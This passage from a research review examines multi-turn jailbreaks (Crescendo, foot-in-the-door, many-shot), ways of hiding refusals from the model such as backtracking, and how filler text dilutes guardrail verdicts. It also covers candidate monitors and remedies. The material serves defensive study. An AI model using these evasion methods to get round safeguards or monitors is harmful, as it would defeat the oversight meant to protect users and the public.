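| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | Zhang and colleagues (AdvBench), 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | Brown and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | *MT-JailBench*, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | *MT-JailBench*, 2026 |
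| GPT-5 | 13% | Brown and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 25% | *MT-JailBench*, 2026 |

The three results for GPT-4o differ by up to 21 percentage points, so comparing models across tests is risky. Some of the high rates also include requests that models often answer without an attack. In the biology test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly.

The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate even more than the choice of model. When *MT-JailBench* counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed, Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74.2% to 64.8%. The rate for FITD, an escalation attack named after the foot-in-the-door technique, fell from 86.8% to 17.6%.

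Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of the single prompts and 11.16% of the multi-turn attacks, while GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% and 24.68%. Both models refused most single harmful requests, but their failure rates over several turns were about five and nine times as high, respectively.

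In their safety reports, OpenAI and Anthropic compare their more recent models with earlier versions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, and attributes this to new safety training. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, although it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 over several turns and did better in a new set of multi-turn tests on election integrity.

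These comparisons suggest that resistance to multi-turn attacks is stable or improving, but they don't provide success rates to add to the table. The 90% measured on GPT-4o may not apply to the models of late 2026.

### Escalation or repeated tries?

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker several chances. It may succeed mainly because of the number of tries, with the gradual increase contributing little. Suppose that a fraction *A* of harmful requests can succeed at all, and that each try at one of these has the same chance *p*. After *k* independent tries, the expected share of requests that have succeeded is

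S(k) = A − A(1 − p)ᵏ

This is a case of the more general curve

S(k) = A − B·exp(−ck)

with *B* = *A* and *c* = −ln(1 − *p*). The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off at *A*. With *A* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, for example, 16% of requests succeed on the first try, 54% within five and 71% within ten, but the share never exceeds 80%. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this, because *p* then increases from one try to the next.

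Several results fit this pattern. Crescendo succeeded in 56% of attempts on GPT-4, but it succeeded at least once on 98% of tasks. *MT-JailBench* repeated complete Crescendo attacks up to 15 times for each harmful request. The share of requests that had succeeded rose steeply over the first few runs and then levelled off, and some requests had still not succeeded by the end. Cisco's figures are also less striking once repeated tries are taken into account. If tries were independent, a failure rate of 2.19% would grow to 11.16% after five or six tries, and one of 2.74% would grow to 24.68% after about ten.

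Even an attack designed for several turns may not depend on gradual escalation. *PsychJail* (2026) studied a trained attacker that uses persuasion over up to five turns. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attacker succeeded on 67% of requests after one turn and only 80% by the third, so in most conversations the later turns came after the attack had worked.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing direct requests, retries and FITD. In the retry condition, the attacker reworded the same request after each refusal, for a fixed number of attempts.

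| Target model | Direct request | Reworded retries | Escalation (FITD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Retries added at most six points, while escalation added at least 39. This gap is weaker evidence for escalation than it looks, because the retries all took place within one conversation. The model could still see its earlier refusals, which probably made it more likely to refuse again. Starting a new conversation for each try avoids this problem. If each try had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 72% of the time, about the same as FITD's success rate on GPT-4o. The true figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others.

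The judging may also have favoured escalation. A lenient judge could count a detailed answer to a related question as a success, and an escalating conversation produces many such answers. FITD's success rate fell sharply under stricter judging in *MT-JailBench*, which makes this a serious possibility but doesn't show that Li and colleagues' judge had the same flaw.

Brown and colleagues made a fairer comparison in one respect, because they limited every attack to twelve calls to the target model per question. The PAIR attack, which keeps rewriting a single request after each failure, did better than Crescendo on four of the seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35.3% against 20.7%). On GPT-5 the two were practically equal, at 13.3% and 13.0%. These results support the view that repeated tries explain much of Crescendo's success, at least for difficult biology questions.

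Yet in the salami experiments, Crescendo beat PAIR in all 15 combinations of model and test set. On GPT-4o, it averaged 5.6 calls per successful attack, compared with 10.7 for PAIR. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that whether multi-turn search outperformed single-turn search depended on the task and the model. But later turns always revealed additional failures, which suggests that some requests succeed only in a longer conversation.

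*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts which look harmless alone become effective attacks within a dialogue. This shows that context matters, but a dialogue also gives the model more opportunities to fail, so comparing one prompt with one conversation can't establish how gradual escalation works.

A decisive experiment would compare repeated tries with escalation, using the same attacking model, harmful requests, judge and number of calls for both. One method would start a new conversation for each try, using what the attacker had learned from previous refusals, and the other would escalate within one conversation. If repeated tries explain the results, both success rates should rise together as the number of calls grows and level off at about the same height. If escalation has an effect of its own, its success rate should level off higher, because it would succeed on requests for which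 separate tries would fail no matter how many were made. Shuffling the messages of the escalating attacks would then show whether their order matters, as it did for some of Li and colleagues' models.

The two explanations call for different monitoring. If attacks succeed because the content escalates, a monitor should look for a trend within a conversation, using the order of the messages as evidence. If they succeed because the attacker tries repeatedly, the order is almost irrelevant, and the monitor should count how often an account returns to the same forbidden subject. That count must span separate conversations, since the attacker can start a new one after every refusal.

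A trend may be hard to detect in time. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and represented each conversation as a path, with similar messages close together. They then trained classifiers to predict from the path whether the attack had succeeded. The classifiers scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but almost entirely because successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Among six-turn conversations alone, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

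The shape of a conversation therefore contains only a little information. The test also compared successful attacks with failed ones and included no ordinary conversations, so it gives no false positive rate for a monitor. The average of 3.3 turns also leaves very few messages from which to establish a trend.

The harmfulness of the replies may not rise smoothly either. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the questions to Llama-3 became more harmful in four equal steps, and the replies' average scores were 1.00, 1.08, 3.02 and 3.26, where 5 was the most harmful. A monitor that looked for a gradual increase would have detected almost no change over the first two turns and then a sudden jump at the third. An output guardrail might catch the replies from the third turn on without any record of earlier turns.

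### Refusals as feedback and as a record

An attacker can infer from a refusal that the last step was too large, then return to the last accepted answer and try a smaller or differently worded step. Automated attacks do this routinely. The version of Crescendo in *MT-JailBench* repeats a turn whenever the judge gives the reply the lowest score, up to three times per turn in the test with limited calls.

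The salami experiments give a rough idea of how much this feedback helps. When Zhang and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Pro unchanged Crescendo messages that had been developed against GPT-4o, the success rate was 36%, compared with 60% for messages adapted to Gemini. On two other models, the unchanged messages did worse by 13 and 21 percentage points. These differences reflect everything an attacker can learn from replies, not just from refusals. Zhang and colleagues' own series of prepared messages needs no feedback and still succeeded on 87% to 93% of the same requests, so an attack can work well without finding out exactly where the limit is.

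Many attacks also remove refusals from the conversation, which researchers call backtracking. The customer's software can leave out the refused message and the refusal when it resends the history, so the model has no sign that it has already declined. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed up to ten backtracks per automated attack, and Ozmen and Majumdar allowed two.

Backtracking removes refused messages from the transcript but not from the provider's log. Suppose an attacker sends 13 messages, the model refuses three, and the attacker deletes each refused message before continuing. The final conversation has ten turns and no refusals, but the log has 13 requests and a refusal rate of 23%. A guardrail that reads only the latest transcript misses these refusals, while a sequence-level monitor can count them if the service records each one and links the requests.

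Refusals can be hard to record accurately. The published version of FITD detects them by searching for phrases such as "I can't", which misses a reply that politely answers only the harmless part of a question. A provider that counted refusals this way would underestimate the refusal rate for models that often give partial answers.

If an attacker escalates in smaller steps, the model will probably refuse a smaller proportion of the requests, but the attack will need more of them. For example, halving the step size might turn 10 requests with a 20% refusal rate into 20 requests with a 10% rate. The rate halves but the count stays at two, which is a reason to record both. Two refusals are weak evidence of an attack, because a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder could easily receive as many.

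Brown and colleagues also tested attacks that split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts and ask each separately. These attacks leave a much clearer record. Although they were meant to avoid refusals, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. A user whose requests fail about half the time should stand out from most customers, but perhaps not from biologists who ask legitimate questions about dangerous organisms. The experiment did not include such a group.

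None of these experiments measured how well the refusal rate separates attackers from ordinary users, so the case for using it as a warning sign is mostly theoretical. It should work best on models that rarely refuse harmless requests, because a refusal is then stronger evidence of an attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, even on sensitive topics.

It is unclear whether a rising or a falling refusal rate should cause concern. A rising rate suggests that a user is pushing harder against the model's limits, but a falling one can mean that the model has started to comply. The simple formula that performed worse than chance in Mishra and colleagues' filler test treated a falling rate as the sign of danger. An attacker who probes for the limit and then gets past it would produce a rise and then a fall.

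## Why does filler text hide a harmful request?

An attacker who uses filler can state the harmful request openly, whereas gradual escalation keeps every message mild. The request can still get past a guardrail because the guardrail gives one verdict on the whole text, and the request is only a small part of it. Researchers call this effect dilution. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of it, on texts of up to about 32,000 words.

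### Dilution or length?

Chen and colleagues took short passages, already labeled safe or unsafe, from 17 public test sets and placed them in neutral text from English Wikipedia. The total length started at 256 words and doubled repeatedly up to 32,768. To make sure the filler was harmless, they first ran it through several guardrails and discarded every piece that any of them flagged. They tested 13 open models, which they count as 15 guardrails because two were tested in both a strict and a loose setting.

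The table shows recall on the unsafe passages for five of the guardrails, and the average over all 13 models at their strict settings.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
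| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Average of 13 models | 76% | 64% | 45% | 33% | 25% |

The share of safe passages that the guardrails correctly passed (recall on safe passages) rose for 11 of the 15 guardrails, and by 1.3 percentage points on average. Most guardrails therefore became more likely to answer "safe" as the text grew. A few failed differently, producing verdicts that the software couldn't read, which counted as errors.

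Padding made the texts longer and also diluted the harmful content, so either change could have caused the misses. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built control texts of the same length by repeating the unsafe passage instead of adding filler. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% on these texts, a loss of 18 points, compared with 51 points on the padded texts. Length lowers recall by itself, perhaps because some guardrails can't process such long inputs properly, but dilution lowers it more. The control may understate the effect of length, since a guardrail that misses one copy of the passage can still detect another.

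Other kinds of filler gave similar results. With real chatbot conversations as filler, the average recall of six guardrails fell from 69% to 27%, and with code it fell from 84% to 49%. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) found the same trend in a different task, in which three small general-purpose models had to identify toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in numbered lists. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when the researchers added more harmless ones.

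### From attention to verdict

Most of these guardrails are language models that read the text and then write a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". While choosing that word, the model spreads its attention over all the tokens in the input. A function called softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so attention given to filler is unavailable for the harmful passage.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the text has *m* unsafe tokens and *n* filler tokens, and that each unsafe token gets *r* times as much attention as a filler token. The unsafe passage then receives a share of

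*mr* / (*mr* + *n*)

With 200 unsafe tokens and *r* = 20, the passage gets 95% of the attention when there are 200 filler tokens, 29% when there are 10,000 and 9% when there are 40,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if the scores that go into softmax stay within fixed limits, the weight on each token approaches zero as the text grows. Training cannot prevent this in an attention head that covers the whole text and uses ordinary softmax, but it can delay it by making *r* larger.

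Chen and colleagues measured this attention in six guardrails. Between the shortest padded text and the longest, which was 128 times as long, attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1, so the guardrails were still focusing considerably on it. In the control, where the unsafe text also grew, attention to it rose.

A guardrail model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and its verdict is "unsafe" if the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe" is positive. The average margin shrank in all six guardrails as the padding grew, and in several of them the margin fell below zero for many unsafe texts. The control showed no such general decline.

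Chen and colleagues adjusted for text length, because longer text alone could have lowered attention, margin and recall together. They still found a correlation of 0.65 between attention and margin, and of 0.83 between margin and recall. They note that these correlations don't prove causation. Two interventions give stronger evidence.

In the first, they hid parts of the input from the guardrails, using texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. Recall was 48% with the whole text visible, 70% with only the unsafe passage visible, and 24% with an equal amount of filler visible instead. Shortening the input therefore helped only when the harmful part remained. In the filler-only case, the guardrails flagged texts without seeing the unsafe passage, so some of the 48% may also be false alarms that happened to fall on unsafe texts.

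In the second experiment, they took the 5% of attention heads that most consistently attended more to unsafe passages than to filler, and multiplied those heads' attention to the unsafe passage by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it slightly. Attention to the passage therefore affects the verdict, but these heads account for only part of the 22 points that the guardrails gained when the filler was hidden.

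### The unsafe share in a growing session

The degree of dilution can be written as the unsafe share,

*s* = (unsafe words) / (total words)

A 128-word passage makes up 50% of a 256-word text. Each time the text doubles in length, that share halves, so after seven doublings it is 0.4%. For passages in a user's prompt, Chen and colleagues found that recall was 74% when the share was above 50% and 32% when it was below 0.5%.

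A session can move through this whole range by growing steadily. In the earlier example, requests start at 2,000 tokens and grow by 8% each time. Suppose that 200 tokens in each request are unsafe. The unsafe share starts at 10%, and each step reduces it by only about 7% of its current value. It reaches 1.25% after 27 steps and falls below 0.5% after 39, when the request has about 40,000 tokens.

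This is an inference, because the study compared separate texts of fixed lengths and did not test text that grew step by step. The inference is fairly safe for a guardrail that has no memory and reads the whole request, because it must treat identical requests the same way, whether the text built up over 39 steps or arrived all at once. The recall figures may not carry over to a real conversation, although the test with chatbot conversations as filler suggests a similar decline.

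If the harmful passage is there from the start of the ramp, the guardrail first checks it when it makes up 10% of the text and is much easier to catch. Dilution therefore mainly protects a request that arrives after the text has become long, and the slow growth only helps to avoid a jump in size that another check might flag. Honest conversations get long too, so a guardrail that reads the full history could become less reliable in them even if nobody adds filler. Service operators can partly avoid this by scoring the newest message separately as well as the whole conversation, but that doesn't help if the newest message is itself very long.

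### Refusals under long context

A harmful request that the detector misses does less damage if the model refuses it, but padding can also change how often models refuse. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks for agents, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding added. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% when the padding was random tokens.

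Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell instead, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. The abstract reports a fall from about 80% to about 10%, while the results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. Both are large drops, but it would be unwise to rely on either number. The other two models changed less. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals fell slightly before jumping near the limit of its context window.

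A drop in refusals doesn't necessarily help an attacker, because padding can also make the model worse at the task. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero even on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. Refusals are therefore a less reliable record of probing, since a user's refusal rate can change with context length even when their intentions don't.

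In other cases, models refused less often but could still carry out the request. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu et al., 2025) combined 80 harmful requests with long, harmless text on related subjects. The attack's success rate rose from 24% to 59% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 24% to 43% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 23% to 29%, only about five more requests. Mistral-7B refused less often as the text grew longer, but the attack's success rate fell slightly, from 58% to 55%, apparently because the model became worse at the tasks.

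Llama and Qwen were both safer when the request came after the long text than when it came before, so Shah and colleagues recommend that developers put the user's goal at the end of the prompt. Unrelated text affected Llama much less than related text did. In LongGuard, by contrast, the guardrails' average recall was about two to four points higher with related filler than with random filler. The models and the guardrails don't seem to have exactly the same weaknesses, which is a reason to use both.

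Measurements inside a model suggest that its refusals may weaken in much the same way as a guardrail's verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2025) studied Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and identified a pattern in its activations that acts as a refusal signal. Removing the signal raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it to harmless requests reduced compliance from 94% to 1%. When the researchers increased the harmless reasoning in the context from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the signal weakened for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones.

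More recent models usually respond safely to an explicit harmful request surrounded by plain filler. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 100 harmful requests. Without surrounding text, every model responded safely every time. With 64,000 tokens around the request, the models still responded safely 95% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. The scoring was lenient, since only an answer that completely fulfilled the request counted as unsafe. Developers have since released newer models, and some context windows are more than ten times as long as the texts tested.

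### Many-shot jailbreaking

Long text can also give the model a pattern to copy. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with many invented exchanges in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains the attack as a form of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Claude 2.0 still refused after a few exchanges, but became increasingly likely to give a harmful answer as the number rose towards 256. The attack was often more effective on larger models, probably because they learn better from examples.

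The full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), reports that effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. In its simplest form, if *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples, then

−ln *p* = *C* · *n*^(−α)

where *C* and α are positive constants. With invented values of *C* = 8 and α = 0.5, *p* is 0.03% after one example, 2% after four, 14% after 16 and 61% after 256. A test with only a few examples could therefore make a model look safe when it isn't.

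Anthropic tried training the model to refuse prompts of this kind, but this only increased the number of examples the attack needed. That could happen if, for instance, training doubled *C* and left α unchanged. An attacker in the invented case would then need four times as many examples to reach the same probability, and a long context window can easily hold that many. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

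Later results are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested several open models of about that size and found that more examples did not consistently improve the attack. It suggests that some developers may have trained their models against long-context attacks, and that small models may retain too little of a long prompt.

The average recall of the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested fell from 93% on the shortest many-shot prompts to 39% on the longest. Dilution is an unlikely explanation because the examples are themselves harmful. One guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard, was apparently imitating the examples, and 88% of its verdicts were unreadable.

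### Remedies and their costs

If filler lowers a harmful text's score, the simplest response is to lower the threshold. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines a detector that averages a harm score over the whole prompt. Adding harmless sentences reduced the score of harmful prompts from 7.86 to −3.8, too low to trigger the detector. Harmless prompts scored much lower, at about −23.7, so the detector could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. This may help explain why Llama Guard 3 had a perfect score in Mishra and colleagues' filler test, which measured ranking on short sessions, but low recall in LongGuard.

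With a new threshold of −18, chosen to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught every padded prompt in the test. This result may be misleading, because the detector would presumably flag long filler even if it contained no harmful request. As the filler grows, the average score approaches the filler's own score, which the paper reports is above the new threshold.

A better remedy is to change how the detector combines scores. If *k* of *n* tokens are harmful and score *h*, while the others score *b*, the average is

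*b* + (*k*/*n*)(*h* − *b*)

and the second term disappears as *n* grows. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* instead gives the most harmful parts the most weight, so harmless text counts for almost nothing. The score then stayed at 57, against a threshold of 6, with up to 256 added sentences.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares averages with maximums on far longer inputs. Its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks from Gemini's internal activations. The long inputs contain entire code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The rolling probe in the table averages the scores within each ten-token window and uses only the highest average. The last two detectors are Gemini models that read the text and give a verdict.

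| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Rolling probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |

Training on long inputs solved the problem but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The rolling probe did almost as well when trained only on short inputs. Taking a maximum can raise false alarms, because every extra token is another chance of one. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

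An operator who can't change the detector can split the text instead. In chunked detection, the guardrail checks each piece separately, and the whole text counts as unsafe if any piece does. This makes the unsafe share much larger within the piece that contains the harmful passage. But if each piece has an independent probability *q* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in *N* pieces is

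1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

A false positive rate of 1% per chunk becomes 47% over 64 chunks. When Chen and colleagues used 512-word chunks, the false positive rate rose from 14% for a single chunk to 35% for 64 chunks. With 64-word chunks, it reached 75% for the longest texts. The rate could be higher on real traffic, because guardrails had already screened the test's filler and removed the pieces most likely to cause false alarms.

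Very small pieces also lose the context that shows whether a sentence is harmful. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser had Llama-3 judge online comments one sentence at a time, it found 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. Scanning in separate windows can also miss harm spread thinly across them, because it assumes that at least one window contains strong evidence (*Prompt Overflow*, 2026).

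Chen and colleagues' second remedy, attention-head sharpening, keeps the text whole. It divides the scores that go into softmax by a number τ below 1, but only in the heads that best pick out unsafe passages. In the simplified calculation above, τ = 0.5 would square *r*, raising it from 20 to 400. With 40,000 filler tokens, the attention on the 200 unsafe tokens would rise from 9% to 67%. The real gain is smaller because the method changes at most a tenth of the heads. Sharpening also requires access to the guardrail's internals, whereas chunking works with any guardrail. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes a replacement for softmax that keeps more attention on important tokens in long texts.

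The table compares the two remedies in the LongGuard test, with scores averaged over six guardrails. With either remedy, the guardrail first checks the text as usual and applies the remedy only if the verdict is "safe". The remedy's settings depend on the length of the text. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe.

| Method | F1 score | False positive rate | Tokens processed, compared with one ordinary check |
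|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 65% | 17% | 1 |
| Chunked detection | 82% | 29% | 1.4 to 2.9 times |
| Attention-head sharpening | 76% | 22% | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

Chunking also raised average recall from 74% to 100% on many-shot prompts and from 65% to 81% on prompts from Shah and colleagues' attack, but those tests contained no harmless texts. The benefit depends heavily on the guardrail. Across five test sets, the two Nemotron guardrails gained about 40 points on average, while PolyGuard gained nothing. Even without a remedy, the false positive rate was 17%, which would be far too high for most services. The rate is that high partly because the test sets include many harmless passages chosen to look suspicious.

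Developers can also make the model's own refusals less sensitive to length. Many services put safety instructions at the start of the context, where later text competes with them for attention. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) compared such instructions with small modifications that act on the model's computation at every token. The researchers trained the modifications on stories and advice that illustrate ethical behaviour, without examples of attacks. Against short attacks on Qwen3.5-4B, both approaches worked about equally well. When the researchers inserted long passages from books between the instructions and the attack, the instructions eventually did worse than no defence, while the modifications remained effective.

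These modifications increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the model worse at coding and using tools. The effects were smaller and less consistent in three other model families, and none of the models had more than about eight billion parameters. An operator can adjust the strength of the modification during use, so Lowet and Kurzeja suggest increasing it only for users or sessions that a monitor has flagged.

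## How fast do requests grow in ordinary use, and when is growth itself the harm?

Almost everyone's requests keep growing, because the software resends the conversation each time. Long requests do make guardrails less reliable, but an operator who flagged users for growing requests would flag almost everyone.

Suppose that each turn adds 600 tokens, counting both the user's message and the reply. Request *n* then carries about 600*n* tokens, so the tenth has 6,000 and the fiftieth has 30,000. After *n* requests, the total number of tokens the service has processed is

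600 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 300*n*(*n* + 1)

After 50 requests this comes to 765,000 tokens, though the conversation contains only 30,000. A 100-turn conversation has twice as much text but takes about 3 million tokens, four times as many.

The figure of 600 is realistic for a chat. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) measured the first exchange of each conversation in ShareGPT, an older public collection of chatbot conversations. The user's message averaged 267 tokens and the reply 311, but about one in a hundred messages had more than 3,264 tokens.

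This growth slows in percentage terms, and the fiftieth request is only 2% larger than the forty-ninth. But the 8% ramp in the earlier examples adds more text with each request. At 30,000 tokens it adds 2,400, four times as much as the chat. An attacker can avoid this difference by adding a constant 600 tokens per turn, but would then need 67 turns to reach 40,000 tokens.

### Agents, documents and summaries

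Few services carry only simple chats. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, covering the year to April 2026. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, and the totals imply an average of about 5,800. Some users consistently sent short prompts, while others sent far larger ones. A single size limit for all customers would therefore be far too loose for some and unusable for others.

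Coding agents send some of the longest requests. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. An agent calls the model again after each round of tool use, so one instruction from the developer led to an average of 8.8 requests. The input was longer than in the session's previous request 99.6% of the time in Claude Code and 96.6% of the time in Codex. A monitor that treated growth as suspicious would have flagged nearly every request in these sessions.

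Requests also grew very gradually. The median request resent about 119,000 tokens and added 875, an increase of less than 1%. The developers recorded their own daily work, mostly research, so other programmers' sessions may differ. But other measurements show the same general pattern. In agent runs on a software-repair benchmark, *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that sessions started with tens of thousands of tokens and then added hundreds per turn. *TokTier* (2026) reports larger additions when an agent works alone, with a median of 3,800 characters per call, because nobody trims the output of its tools.

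An uploaded document produces a sudden jump instead. If the user whose chat grows by 600 tokens per turn adds a 20,000-token contract in the tenth turn, that request contains 26,000 tokens instead of 6,000. The next forty requests also include the contract unless the software removes it. By the fiftieth request, the contract has added 820,000 tokens to the total sent across all requests, more than the rest of the conversation combined.

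Caching makes re-sent text cheaper but does not shrink the request. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a request and reuses them if the next request begins the same way. At the prices Zhu and colleagues used, reading a cached token cost about a tenth as much as processing a new one. With perfect caching, the input for the fifty-turn chat would cost as much as 103,500 new tokens instead of 765,000. In the coding sessions, 95.7% of the input came from the cache, but reading it made up 59.5% of the estimated cost.

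Automatic summarising shrinks the request whenever the context window is nearly full, so steady growth becomes a sawtooth. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such reset in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 resets. After a reset, the size of the latest request is a poor measure of how much text the user has sent. A user could keep adding filler while every request stayed within the limit, so a monitor needs a separate count of the text received since the session began.

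### Telling stuffing from honest growth

Several features could in principle separate context-stuffing from ordinary growth, but researchers seem to have tested only one of them, growth from one call to the next, as a defence. The case for the others rests on traffic measurements and reasoning.

The most promising measure is the number of tokens the user has added, not counting those the software sends again. In the invented session described at the start, the number added per turn kept rising, while in the harmless version it stayed level. A provider that keeps the previous request can find the new part by comparing the two texts.

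Counting every uncached token as new could badly overstate growth, though it would be easier because providers already keep cache records. Caches expire, often while a person is reading or thinking, and the service then has to process the old history again. In Zhu and colleagues' data, such misses caused 3.8 times as much processing as new text did. A user who returns after a break could therefore appear to have just added a large amount of text.

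A monitor also has to compare each request with the right earlier one. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of users' repeat calls to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous call. No person types that fast, and some of these users are probably programs running many conversations at once. If a monitor put all of an account's requests in a single sequence, it would record large jumps caused only by switching between conversations.

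The platform's records had no session identifiers, so Nixon and colleagues reconstructed sessions from token counts. For each request, they searched the user's ten most recent unmatched requests for one that, together with its reply, would fit inside the new input, and chose the closest fit if there were several. This was good enough for simulating a cache, but a security monitor that used it would treat a conversation as new whenever a summary shortened the history. The method's error rate also can't be measured without true session labels.

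Growth between calls, the only feature tested, helped to stop the malicious tool in the opening example two turns sooner. That is encouraging, but most of agents' normal additions are under 1,000 tokens while a few are tens of thousands, so the false positive rate on harmless sessions matters at least as much as the speed of detection.

Because filler does little for the task, a monitor could look for it by measuring how closely the added text relates to the user's question, or how much of it duplicates earlier text. Both measures could also flag ordinary requests, since most of a long contract is irrelevant to a question about one clause, and error logs repeat the same lines thousands of times. Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, could catch random characters but would probably miss ordinary prose, such as the Wikipedia passages used to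 hide harmful requests in the LongGuard tests.

Another option is to monitor the model while it works. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026) presents such a monitor for attacks that make a reasoning model spend its effort on a decoy task. Aziz and Kibria note that input classifiers often miss these attacks because the injected text can look harmless. But the monitor targets wasted computation, and filler can hide a harmful request without making the model do anything unusual.

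Comparing an account with its own past would allow for the large differences between customers. Nixon and colleagues found that histories of users and models contain patterns that could help with caching and scheduling, but they did not study attacks. Honest users also change their habits abruptly. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a coding agent can go from a few thousand tokens per request to over 100,000 in a day. A baseline that adapts to such changes can also adapt to a slow attack.

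The last candidate is the ratio of input to output. This ratio can be very high in ordinary use. The median coding request had over 500 times as many input tokens as output tokens, and the ratio rises in any long chat because the history grows and the replies do not. The ratio of newly added text to the reply works better. It is about four to one for the coding agents and slightly under one to one for the ShareGPT exchanges. Even then, the normal ratio depends on the service. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests on a commercial marketplace and found that input and output lengths differed across model families and sizes.

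### When the target is the bill or the server

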